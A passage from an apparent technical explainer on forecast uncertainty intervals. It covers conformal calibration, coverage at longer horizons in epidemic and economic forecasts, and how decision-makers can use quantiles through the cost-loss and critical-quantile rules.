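This argument requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025, *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*). Independent deliveries under constant conditions meet this requirement, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. The data can follow any distribution and the forecasting model can be poor, although a poor model will produce wider intervals.

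For n calibration cases and exchangeable data, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the new outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two calibration scores are equal. With nine cases and a nominal level of 80%, the probability must be between 80% and 90%, and in this example it is exactly 80%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer cases, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, and the method has to return an interval containing every possible outcome.

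The guaranteed probability is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn, so the nine deliveries it has may give an interval that is too wide or too narrow. If the company keeps using the same width, its long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%. For a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points with 307 calibration cases and 0.7 with 1,024.

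The guarantee also doesn't apply to each end of the interval separately, so all the misses could be late deliveries. A company that needs an upper limit should calibrate that limit directly, using the signed errors (actual delay minus forecast). With nine cases, the 90% upper limit would be the forecast plus the largest signed error.

### Calibrating a highest density region

Calibrating with the absolute error always gives an interval centred on the forecast. To calibrate a highest density region, the forecaster replaces the absolute error with the density-rank value H, which is at most 0.80 when the outcome lies inside the forecast's 80% region.

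Suppose the nine calibration values are 0.08, 0.21, 0.34, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.97. The eighth-smallest is 0.91, so the forecaster reports the model's 91% region as the 80% region. For the exponential delivery forecast with a mean of 10 days, the HDI widens from 0–16.1 days to 0–24.1 days. For the customs forecast with two peaks, the first piece widens from 3.3–6.7 days to 3.0–7.0 days, and the second from 23.2–26.8 days to 22.2–27.8 days.

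*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* explains why H is a better score than the density itself. The probability enclosed by a fixed density cutoff varies between forecasts, but an H threshold of 0.91 means the same for a delivery with a mean delay of 10 days as for one with a mean delay of 50 days.

Some users need a single continuous interval. Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026), in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, divide each forecast into many ranges of equal probability. They start with the shortest range and keep adding the shorter of its neighbours until the interval contains the observed outcome. The score is the number of ranges in that interval, and the conformal threshold for that score determines how many ranges to include in future intervals. This produces short intervals for lopsided forecasts, but not for forecasts with two separate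 peaks.

Caprio and colleagues show that conformal regions are closely related to highest density regions even when the forecaster does not specify a density. If at least one possible outcome fits the past data perfectly, the conformal region is the highest density region for a set of distributions, each of which gives the region at least the nominal probability.

### Tests on tabular foundation models

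Tabular foundation models predict one column of a table from the others. The user supplies rows with known outcomes as examples, and the model returns a predictive distribution for each new row. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) tested the 95% highest density regions of two such models, TabPFN and TabICL.

Each test had 1,536 rows with known outcomes. The uncalibrated method gave all of them to the model as examples. The calibrated method used 512 as examples and kept 1,024 for calibration, so its threshold was the 974th-smallest value of H.

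| Outcome and model | Coverage before calibration | Coverage after calibration | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal citation index, TabPFN | 91.5% | 94.8% | +26% |
| Journal citation index, TabICL | 92.9% | 94.9% | +23% |
| Anime ratings, TabPFN | 88.5% | 95.0% | +26% |
| Anime ratings, TabICL | 91.4% | 95.0% | +9% |
| Insurance claims, TabPFN | 92.9% | 94.9% | +17% |
| Insurance claims, TabICL | 93.8% | 95.1% | +11% |

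The regions are longer partly because the model is given fewer examples. When Park and colleagues used the same 512 examples with and without calibration, the journal regions grew by only 15% for TabPFN and 13% for TabICL.

Calibration can also make regions shorter. In a simulation with two well-separated peaks, TabICL's uncalibrated regions contained 98.3% of outcomes. With the same examples, calibration lowered coverage to 94.9% and cut total length by 32%. In three simulations of this kind, calibrated highest density regions were 15% to 57% shorter than the single intervals from two other conformal methods, with similar coverage.

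Keeping more rows for calibration made coverage more reliable but predictions of the mean less accurate, because fewer rows were left for prediction. In nine simulations with TabPFN, coverage differed from 95% by an average of 1.0 percentage point with 307 calibration rows and 0.5 with 1,024. Chance variation in the calibration sample would produce gaps of about this size. A user who also needs a good point forecast may prefer a more even split.

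The improvement varied across journals. Park and colleagues divided the journals into ten groups of similar journals. The average coverage error fell in seven groups for TabPFN and five for TabICL. Average coverage was close to 95% for both.

### What one threshold cannot correct

Split conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage in each situation. Suppose a model's regions are too narrow for international deliveries and too wide for domestic ones. A higher threshold widens both, and can bring average coverage to 80% while international coverage stays below 80% and domestic coverage stays above it.

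The company could calibrate the two kinds of delivery separately if it had enough past cases of each. It cannot do this for every combination of route, season, supplier and cargo, because most combinations will have few or no past cases. Park and colleagues cite a general result that, without further assumptions, no method can provide useful, exact guarantees for every situation from finite data.

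*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* separates the extra length of a region into two parts:

extra length = (actual coverage − nominal level)/f* + cost of misplaced outcomes

An interval's length can differ from that of the true highest density region, whose density cutoff is f*, for two reasons. The first is a difference in coverage. In the delivery example, f* is 0.02 per day, so each additional percentage point of coverage adds about half a day. The second is that the interval includes outcomes with a low density or leaves out ones with a high density. The equal-tailed delivery interval has exactly 80% coverage, so the second reason accounts for all of its extra 5.9 days.

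The usual conformal method corrects errors in the estimated density only on average across situations. The paper proposes a two-stage method to improve coverage within each situation:

1. Estimate the predictive density from one part of the data. This gives a set of nested candidate regions for each situation.
2. Use another part of the data to estimate, by regression, how often outcomes in similar situations fall inside each candidate.
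3. Use this estimated coverage, instead of the model's own probability, as the conformal score.

Coverage in each situation is easier to estimate than a whole density. With one explanatory variable, one outcome and a density smooth enough to have two derivatives, reducing the coverage error tenfold takes about 300 times as much data, while reducing the density error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the paper's conditions, the two-stage method reduces the coverage error at the faster rate even if the density estimate never approaches the truth. However, a poor density estimate still makes the regions longer than necessary.

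### Time series and changing conditions

Time series often violate exchangeability because the order of the observations matters. Sales may grow, calm and turbulent periods may alternate, and this week's error may resemble last week's. If errors have become larger, intervals calibrated on old errors will be too narrow.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested isotonic recalibration, which relabels a model's quantiles to match past frequencies. If 20% of past outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantile, the method uses a lower quantile as the 10% quantile. When the researchers calibrated on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested on later ones, the average gap between the quantiles' stated levels and the observed frequencies fell by 37%. It fell by 67% when they chose the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, but this used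 later outcomes that a real forecaster would not yet have.

Relabelling raised the coverage of the Chronos-2 intervals for Seattle traffic from 77% to 91%, close to the nominal 90%. It did little to correct errors that depended on the size of the forecast. For example, when the model Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Its low forecasts had errors in the opposite direction, so the problem did not show in the average, and a single relabelling could not correct both.

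A simple response to changing conditions is to calibrate on a rolling window of recent errors. A short window adapts quickly but gives a noisy width, while a long one is more stable but keeps old errors for longer. Adaptive conformal methods also respond directly to hits and misses. In one simple version, a forecaster who wants 80% intervals updates the half-width h after each outcome:

new h = h + g × (m − 0.2)

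Here m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and g sets how quickly the half-width adjusts. Suppose a company forecasts weekly demand and sets g to 10 units. The half-width grows by 8 units after a miss and shrinks by 2 after a hit, so it has no net change over a period with one miss for every four hits.

Adding up the changes over T weeks gives

observed miss rate − 0.2 = (final h − initial h)/(g × T)

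This equation holds for any sequence of outcomes, exchangeable or not. If the half-width rises from 64 to 128 units over 100 weeks, the miss rate is 6.4 percentage points above 20%. If the half-width stays within fixed limits, the difference between the miss rate and 20% shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

The correction takes time. Suppose the company's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 50 units, so the correct half-width is 64. If the standard deviation suddenly doubles, the correct half-width becomes 128. With g at 10, the interval takes about 15 weeks to make half of this adjustment, and the company should expect about six misses during that time instead of three. Intervals for forecasts made several weeks ahead adjust even later, because the company must wait for each outcome before updating the width.

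Setting g to 40 would cut the 15 weeks to about four. But the half-width would grow by 32 units after every miss and shrink by 8 after every hit, even when conditions were stable. Coverage falls more when the interval is too narrow than it rises when the interval is too wide, so the intervals would have to be about 10% wider on average than a correct constant width to reach 80% coverage overall. With g at 10, the extra width is about 2%.

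Changing only the width is also inefficient when the forecasts are biased. If demand rises by one standard deviation and the forecasts do not follow, a symmetric interval has to become 44% wider to restore 80% coverage. Moving its centre would restore coverage without extra width. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes one adaptive method that estimates the bias and recentres the interval, and another that combines rolling calibration with continual updates. Both were designed for other kinds of forecasting model, and according to the survey neither had been evaluated on time-series foundation models.

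Adaptive intervals can have correct long-run coverage without being useful. A forecaster could reach 80% coverage by reporting every possible value in four weeks out of five and a range of impossible values in the fifth. Evaluators should also compare the adaptive method's interval score with that of a simple method, such as a rolling window, and check coverage in the weeks after conditions change.

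## How intervals should widen at longer horizons

How much wider a forecast interval should be at longer horizons depends on how long the effect of a surprise lasts. If an unexpected rise in sales disappears by the following month, a forecast for next year is almost as certain as one for next month. If the rise is permanent and others may follow, uncertainty keeps growing with the horizon.

### How errors accumulate

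Suppose a quantity receives one surprise per period, and the surprises are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The error of a one-step forecast from the correct model then has a standard deviation of 1, however long the effect of each surprise lasts.

In a random walk, each value equals the previous value plus a new surprise. The best forecast at every horizon is the latest value, so the error after h steps is the sum of h surprises. The variances of independent surprises add up, which makes the variance h and the standard deviation

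√h

At four steps it is 2.0.

In an autoregression, the quantity drifts back towards its long-run mean. With a coefficient φ of 0.8, it keeps 80% of its distance from the mean at each step, so a surprise shrinks to 0.8 of its original size after one step and to 0.64 after two. The variance of the error after h steps is

1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1)) = (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

At four steps the forecast error variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 = 2.31, so the standard deviation is 1.52. As h increases, φ^(2h) approaches zero and the standard deviation levels off at 1/√0.36 = 1.67, which is the standard deviation of the quantity's long-run distribution.

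| Horizon | Error, random walk | Error, autoregression | 80% interval width, random walk | 80% interval width, autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 steps | 2.00 | 1.52 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 steps | 2.83 | 1.64 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 12 steps | 3.46 | 1.66 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

A wide interval is therefore not necessarily a fault, and it may be correct for a fan (a series of intervals that spread out with the horizon) to stop widening. If a forecaster used the autoregression's interval widths for the random walk, the 80% intervals would contain only 67% of outcomes at four steps and 46% at twelve.

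Errors can also grow faster than the square root of the horizon. Suppose an epidemic's weekly growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a random walk. A surprise in the growth rate then persists in every later week, so its effect on the number of cases accumulates. The variance of the error in log cases after h weeks is 1² + 2² + … + h² times the one-week variance, so the standard deviation at four weeks is √30, or about 5.5, times the one-week value.

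### Uncertain parameters and structural breaks

These formulas assume that the forecaster knows the process exactly. Errors in estimated parameters often matter more at longer horizons. Suppose a random walk also has a constant drift, which the forecaster estimates from n past changes. The estimate has a variance of 1/n, and the forecast repeats its error at every step, so the total variance is

h + h²/n

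With 20 past changes, the standard deviation at twelve steps is 4.4 instead of 3.5. An 80% interval that ignores this added uncertainty would contain 79% of outcomes at one step, 76% at four and 69% at twelve.

In an autoregression, the fan's final width depends strongly on the coefficient φ. Raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the long-run standard deviation from 1.67 to 2.29. A short record may not contain enough data to distinguish the two values of φ.

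A structural break is a lasting change in the process, such as one caused by a new competitor or a new virus variant. Suppose the mean of the autoregression has a 2% chance of jumping in each period, the quantity jumps with it, and jump sizes have a standard deviation of 5. The chance of at least one jump is 2% within one step but 22% within twelve. At one step, the 80% interval should be about 3% wider than without breaks. At twelve steps, it should be about a third wider, and the 95% interval should be twice as wide. Breaks therefore widen the outer intervals of a fan most, and they can keep the fan widening after the intervals from the original autoregression would have levelled off.

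### Judging the width at each horizon

Evaluators should start by measuring coverage separately at each horizon. Suppose a forecaster issues 80% intervals for a random walk at horizons of one to four steps, and every interval extends 1.96 one-step standard deviations on either side of the forecast. Coverage is 95%, 83%, 74% and 67% at the four horizons. The average is 80%, so the intervals would look calibrated if the horizons were pooled, even though they are too wide at the first two horizons and too narrow at the last two.

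An interval's width can be compared with past errors at the same horizon. The *CAST methodology* of ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, describes a system that builds its intervals from such errors. The system forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country for each of the next six four-week periods. It uses an adapted form of conformal prediction to set the ends of the intervals separately for each place and horizon, then smooths the widths across horizons.

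Smoothing helps because extreme errors are rare. With 50 independent, normally distributed errors, the estimated 90% quantile has a standard error of about a fifth of its distance from the centre. An unsmoothed fan could narrow from one horizon to the next by chance.

The interval score then shows whether the forecast at that horizon is better than an interval based on long-run frequencies, such as the middle 80% of past values. For the autoregression, this long-run interval has an expected score of 5.9. The correct forecast scores 3.5 at one step, 5.3 at four and 5.8 at twelve, so its advantage falls from 40% to 9% and then to 0.2%. A forecaster who wrongly treated the autoregression as a random walk would score 9.3 at twelve steps, much worse than the long-run interval. The random-walk intervals would be too wide, containing 95% of outcomes instead of 80%.

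Bracher and colleagues also recommend averaging scores separately for each horizon, because scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate an overall average.

### Consistency across horizons

Forecasts of the same date at different horizons should also fit together. A forecaster who makes good use of new information should not do worse on Thursday than on Monday when predicting Friday's sales, because Monday's forecast is still available. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, turned this idea into statistical tests for forecasts of the mean. Average squared error should not fall as the horizon increases, and the variance of the forecasts should not rise. For a stable process and an ideal forecaster,

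variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + average squared error

In the autoregression, the outcomes have a variance of 2.78. The forecasts have a variance of 1.78 one step ahead and 0.47 four steps ahead, while their squared error rises from 1.00 to 2.31. The forecasts vary less at longer horizons because they stay closer to the long-run mean.

Patton and Timmermann give an example of how a badly chosen model can violate these rules. Each value depends slightly on the previous one (with a coefficient of 0.1) and strongly on the one before that (0.8). A forecaster who uses only the latest value, with a separate model for each horizon, has an average squared error of 75% of the outcome's variance at one step but 28% at two steps. The forecaster would do better to keep the two-step forecast than to update it.

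Evaluators can check the variance of the forecasts without knowing the outcomes, which helps when statistical agencies keep revising the data. But the check detects only internal inconsistency, so forecasts from an invented process with no connection to the real quantity could pass.

Even tests that use outcomes can miss serious problems. In simulations with 100 observations, Patton and Timmermann found that the squared-error test had almost no power to detect noise added to forecasts. A test based on revisions worked better. It checks whether the variance of a revision is at most twice its covariance with the outcome. Useful revisions move with the outcome, but noise increases their variance without increasing that covariance.

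They applied the tests to the Greenbook forecasts, which US Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings. The data covered 79 quarters, with horizons from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. A combination of the tests rejected consistency at the 5% level for output growth and two measures of inflation. For one of these measures, the GDP deflator, the variance of the forecasts rose with the horizon. However, central banks often assume a particular path for interest rates, which can affect the results even if staff use their information well.

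The tests also ignore errors in estimated parameters, and in small samples these errors can make good forecasts violate the rules. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons* (2011) proposes a simulation method that allows for them.

Patton and Timmermann note that the rule for squared error extends to other expected losses. If a forecaster uses all available information, the average interval score should not improve at longer horizons, but the average width can still fall. Suppose a company's delivery takes between 0 and 2 days if a port is open and between 0 and 100 days if it is closed, with all times in each range equally likely. The port has a 5% chance of being closed. Once the company knows whether the port is open, its 80% equal-tailed interval is either 1.6 or 80 days wide, with an average width of 5.5 days. A week earlier, when it doesn't know, the correct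 interval is only 1.7 days wide, because it leaves out the longest 10% of delivery times and the chance of a delivery taking more than 2 days is less than 5%. The expected score is still worse at the longer horizon, at 25.9 compared with 6.2.

Intervals forecast on the same day can also narrow at longer horizons because some dates are easier to predict than others. In August, an ice cream company may be more certain of its January sales than of its September sales. Squared errors at different horizons are comparable only if the process is stable or the evaluator compares forecasts of the same dates.

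### When a forecast stops adding information

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast*, call a forecast useless when its error variance is no smaller than the variance of the outcome. The long-run mean would then predict at least as well. They developed tests to find the longest horizon at which forecasts are still informative.

The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) reports results for the average forecasts of professional economists, collected by Consensus Economics. The data covered the G7 countries from 1995 to 2016 and the euro area from 2002. On average, forecasts of quarterly output growth were informative up to about two quarters ahead, and forecasts of consumer price inflation up to about three.

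Inflation is not necessarily easier to predict, because the inflation forecasts were for growth over a whole year. That is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, some of which were already known. According to the Bundesbank article, a three-quarter limit for annual inflation means that forecasts of the quarterly rate are informative only for the current quarter. Comparisons of horizons therefore have to use the same definition of growth.

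The limit is not always sharp. In the autoregression, a forecast eight steps ahead still has a correlation of 0.17 with the outcome. With 88 independent outcomes, the number of quarters from 1995 to 2016, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.11, so a test would often fail to detect this. In practice, errors in the estimated parameters can outweigh such a small amount of information, in which case the forecaster would do better to report the long-run interval.

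A random walk has no such limit, because it has no stable long-run distribution. The latest value remains informative at every horizon, even though the interval around it keeps growing.

A forecast that no longer helps predict the mean may still help predict the spread. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, by Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), reproduces Federal Reserve staff estimates of how large their forecast errors might be four quarters ahead. These estimates change with financial strain and other economic conditions. In December 2018, the 90% interval for the error in the output growth forecast ran from −1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. If these conditions help predict the size of errors, the interval at a given horizon should be wider in turbulent periods than in calm ones. Evaluators can detect the benefit of this adjustment with the interval score but not by comparing squared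 errors.

### One date or the whole path

The earlier example of monthly sales showed that intervals with the right coverage on each date often miss part of the path. If errors are independent, the chance that twelve 80% intervals all contain the outcome is 0.8¹², or about 7%. To raise that chance to 80%, each interval would need a nominal level of about 98.2%, which would make it 84% wider than an 80% interval if errors are normal.

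Errors in successive months are often correlated, which makes it more likely that all the values fall inside their intervals. For a random walk, 80% intervals contain all of the first four values about 58% of the time, compared with 41% for independent errors. Over twelve steps, they contain all the values about 40% of the time, which is half the nominal 80%.

A forecaster who can simulate whole paths can construct a band for the path directly:

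1. Simulate many paths and calculate the standard deviation at each horizon.
2. For each path, find its largest distance from the central forecast, measured in standard deviations.
3. Take the value that 80% of these distances do not exceed, and extend the band by that many standard deviations at every horizon.

The right kind of interval depends on the user's decision. A hotel staffing one particular day needs the interval for that date, while a company that must never run out of cash during the year needs to consider the whole path. Bracher and colleagues suggest forecasting the highest weekly number of cases over a period, because separate weekly forecasts often give a poor picture of peak demand for healthcare.

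A total over several dates needs its own interval. If monthly errors are independent, adding up the lower and upper ends of twelve monthly intervals gives a range for the annual total that is about three and a half times too wide, because high months partly cancel out low ones.

### Coverage in epidemic forecasts

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) assessed forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions in the United States by horizon. The FluSight ensemble took the median of the participating teams' forecasts at each quantile. The table shows how often the 95% intervals from the ensemble and three other models contained the reported number of admissions.

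| Model and season | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight ensemble, 2021–22 | 89.3% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| FluSight ensemble, 2022–23 | 85.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, 2021–22 | 71.1% | 65.8% | 59.8% | 56.5% |
| UMass-trends_ensemble, 2021–22 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| CMU-TimeSeries, 2022–23 | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |

The ensemble's intervals were too narrow at one week and did not widen enough after that. If its errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the 2022–23 intervals should have been about 34% wider at one week and 60% wider at four. Real epidemic errors are less regular. Weekly coverage across states and territories fell as low as 29% for one-week forecasts that season and 15% for four-week forecasts.

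In 2022–23, CMU-TimeSeries's intervals started too narrow but widened at about the right rate, since their coverage barely changed with the horizon. In 2021–22, UMass-trends_ensemble's 95% intervals had nearly perfect coverage, but its 50% intervals contained 71% of outcomes. Its overall score was slightly worse than that of the FluSight ensemble, whose 95% intervals missed the outcome more often.

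Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths kept their coverage better at longer horizons. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 28 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Over horizons of one to four weeks, the Hub ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while coverage for individual models ranged from 31% to 93%. For most models, coverage did not change substantially between one and four weeks.

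Average scores did get worse, but some deterioration is unavoidable. The Hub's simple baseline, which used the latest number of deaths as its central forecast, had an average weighted interval score of 35.8 at one week and 70.1 at four. This is close to the doubling expected from calibrated forecasts of a random walk. Two teams also made 20-week forecasts for every state, and their scores were 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week, compared with 4.5 times for a random walk. The scores alone therefore don't show that the long-range forecasts were poor. The largest increase in these teams' scores came from outcomes above the forecasts, which is stronger evidence. Cramer and colleagues concluded from it that the models had underestimated the chance of a new rise in deaths.

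COVID-19 cases were harder to predict than deaths. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that an ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals for cases had about the right coverage one week ahead but were increasingly too narrow after that. Its 95% intervals for deaths were well calibrated at every horizon up to four weeks. Deaths lag infections, so many of the infections that will lead to deaths in the next few weeks have already happened, while new cases a few weeks ahead depend on infections that have yet to occur.

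Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that coverage of US case forecasts was also worse at four weeks than at one. But when a forecast was made mattered at least as much as its horizon. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories even one week ahead, so widening only the intervals for longer horizons would not have corrected the problem.

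In response, the organisers of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub limited its official ensemble to shorter horizons from late September 2021: one week ahead for cases and 14 days for hospital admissions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts that December.

### What central bank records can show

The Greenbook and Consensus studies measured the errors of point forecasts, so their results show how wide economic intervals need to be, but not whether central banks' published intervals were wide enough. The Bundesbank found in 2014 that errors in two-year-ahead forecasts of major economic variables were more spread out than errors from simply predicting the mean. An interval centred on such a forecast would have to be wider than the long-run interval to have the same coverage.

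Coverage at long horizons is hard to measure because there are few separate outcomes. Twenty years of two-year-ahead forecasts contain only ten periods that don't overlap. The standard error for 80% coverage is then about 13 percentage points, so even perfectly calibrated intervals could easily contain only six of the ten outcomes, or all ten. Quarterly forecasts add only some information because they overlap. According to the Bundesbank article, projections over several years also call for caution because they rest on assumptions about interest rates and are closer to scenarios than to forecasts.

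### Forecasts that become more lopsided

For many quantities that cannot be negative, the forecast becomes more lopsided as the horizon lengthens and uncertainty grows. Suppose a health authority expects a median of 100 cases a week at every horizon, and the logarithm of the number of cases follows a random walk whose weekly changes are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. A fall to 50 cases is then as likely as a rise to 200, although the rise is 100 cases and the fall is only 50.

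| Horizon | 80% equal-tailed interval | 80% HDI | Probability above the HDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 77 to 129 | 74 to 125 | 13% |
| 4 weeks | 60 to 167 | 49 to 148 | 16% |
| 16 weeks | 36 to 279 | 14 to 200 | 19% |

The HDI is 2% shorter than the equal-tailed interval at one week and 23% shorter at sixteen weeks. It also shifts downwards, because the most likely number of cases falls from 96 to 53 even though the median stays at 100. Someone looking at a fan of HDIs might think the authority expected the epidemic to shrink.

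A hospital that used the upper end of each HDI to plan its capacity would also unknowingly accept a growing risk of having more cases than planned. With equal-tailed intervals, that risk would stay at 10%.

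## What an interval can tell someone who must act

Whether a hospital should accept a 10% risk of having more cases than planned depends on how much harm a shortage would do and how much spare capacity would cost. Two standard decisions are whether to pay for protection and what quantity to choose, such as how much to order. The best choice in each case follows from one number in the forecast, which an interval may not provide.

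### Whether to pay for protection

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L, which will otherwise occur if the outcome passes some threshold. The chance of passing it is the exceedance probability, p. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't protect pays L with probability p, so the expected cost is p × L. Protecting is cheaper on average if C is less than p × L, or

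p > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

In the delivery example, suppose the company will lose $100,000 if the delivery is more than 20 days late, because a production line will stop. It can prevent this by renting a substitute machine for $12,000. In thousands of dollars, L is 100 and C is 12, so the company should rent the machine if the exceedance probability is above 12%. For an exponential delay with a mean of 10 days, this probability is

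1 − F(20) = e^(−20/10) = 13.5%

The expected loss without protection is therefore 13.5, and renting the machine for 12 is the better choice.

The 80% HDI runs from 0 to 16.1 days, and the remaining 20% of the probability all lies above it. A manager who sees only the interval may assume that 10% lies beyond each end. The chance of a delay over 16.1 days would then seem to be 10%, and the chance of one over 20 days even smaller. Because that is below 12%, the manager would instead decide not to rent the machine.

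The equal-tailed interval, 1.1 to 23.0 days, would not have misled the manager in this way. It contains 20 days, and 10% of the probability lies above 23.0 days, so the chance of a delay longer than 20 days must be at least 10%. But the manager cannot tell from the interval whether that chance is above 12%. Another forecast could have the same interval but give only a 1% chance to delays between 20 and 23.0 days. The chance of a delay longer than 20 days would then be 11%, and the company should not rent the machine.

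Even with both intervals and the correct probability beyond each end, a company can tell only that the exceedance probability is between 10% and 20%. This is enough to decide whether to act if its C/L is below 10% or above 20%, but not if its C/L is 12%.

Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015, *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*) show that the cost-loss rule also works with a quantile. The user should protect if the quantile at level 1 − C/L is above the threshold. In the delivery example, the 88% quantile is 21.2 days, above the 20-day threshold. A 76% equal-tailed interval would have this quantile as its upper end, so it would be enough to make the decision, but a forecaster who didn't know the company's costs would have no reason to choose that level.

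### What the cost-loss rule assumes

The rule holds only if protection prevents the whole loss. If the substitute machine would save only 80 of the 100, the threshold becomes 12/80, or 15%, and the company should not rent the machine because 13.5% is below that.

It also assumes that the forecast is calibrated. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain that users of an uncalibrated forecast should look at how often the event followed similar forecasts in the past. If only 10% of deliveries given a 13.5% chance of being more than 20 days late were that late, protection at a cost of 12 would not be worthwhile.

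Finally, the rule assumes the company must decide now. If it could still rent the machine at the same price after 10 days, it should wait at least that long. The delivery has a 63% chance of arriving by then, so the expected cost falls from 12 to 4.4. If the delivery has not arrived by then, the chance of a total delay of more than 20 days has risen to 37%, and the original interval is out of date.

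Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, update forecasts for Indian farmers to account for the monsoon not having begun yet. In one region, past onset dates alone gave a 9% chance that the monsoon would begin in the week after 26 June. Given that it had not begun by 26 June, the chance was 42%.

A company that follows the rule will often pay for protection it turns out not to need, about 86% of the time in the delivery example. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against judging decisions by their outcomes. A doctor who correctly sees that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis has not reasoned badly if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Aitken and colleagues add that one season's harvest cannot show whether a forecast helped farmers, because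 a farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that has a lower expected yield.

### The same forecast for different users

A forecast can be valuable to one user and useless to another. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, measures this with relative economic value:

relative value = (A − B)/(A − P)

A is the user's average cost when they rely only on the event's long-run frequency, B when they use the forecast, and P when they have perfect foresight.

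Suppose half of the company's deliveries have a mean delay of 5 days and half a mean delay of 15 days, and the forecast shows which is which. The chance of a delay over 20 days is 1.8% for the first kind and 26% for the second, or 14% overall. Without the forecast, the company would pay 12 to protect every delivery. With it, the company protects only the second kind, and its average cost falls to 6.9. Perfect foresight would reduce the cost to 1.7, so the forecast has a relative value of 49%.

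If protection cost 1 instead of 12, the company should protect every delivery, with or without the forecast. If it cost 30, the company should protect none of them. The forecast would have no value in either case, although its calibration and sharpness would not change.

### How much to order

Now suppose that each unit of shortage costs a and each unit of surplus costs b. A shop that plans to order x units considers adding one more. The extra unit prevents a shortage if demand is above x, which has probability 1 − F(x). Otherwise it is left over. The shop should therefore keep adding units as long as a × (1 − F(x)) is greater than b × F(x). The two are equal when

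F(x) = a/(a + b)

The best order is the quantile at this level, called the critical quantile. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that ordering this quantity applies the cost-loss rule to each additional unit. If covering a unit in advance costs C and leaving a needed unit uncovered costs L, then b is C, a is L − C, and the level is again 1 − C/L.

*Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, applies the rule to a baker. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so the baker loses $1.40 for each bagel too few and 10 cents for each one left over. The critical level is 1.40/1.50, or about 93%. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618 bagels. Shortages and leftovers would then cost about $16 a day on average, compared with $48 if the baker made the point forecast of 500.

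Baking 603 bagels, the upper end of the 80% interval, would cost only about 40 cents a day more than baking 618. The difference is small only because the baker's critical quantile happens to be close to that end. If the ingredients cost $1.00 per bagel, the baker would lose 50 cents on each missing bagel and $1.00 on each leftover one. The best number would then be the 33% quantile, 466 bagels, with an average loss of $44 a day, compared with $108 for 603 bagels.

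The delivery company faces a similar decision if it has to book a substitute machine in advance for a fixed number of days. Suppose each unneeded booked day costs 1, and each day without a machine costs a. The table shows the best booking for different values of a, and the expected cost of booking up to the end of each 80% interval instead.

| Cost of a day without a machine | Critical quantile | Best booking | Lowest expected cost | Expected cost, booking to end of HDI (16.1 days) | Expected cost, booking to end of equal-tailed interval (23.0 days) |
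|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.9 days | 6.9 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 16.1 days | 16.1 | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 23.0 days | 23.0 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| 19 | 95% | 30.0 days | 30.0 | 46.1 | 33.0 |

The best booking and its expected cost are the same number because the forecast is exponential and an unneeded day costs 1.

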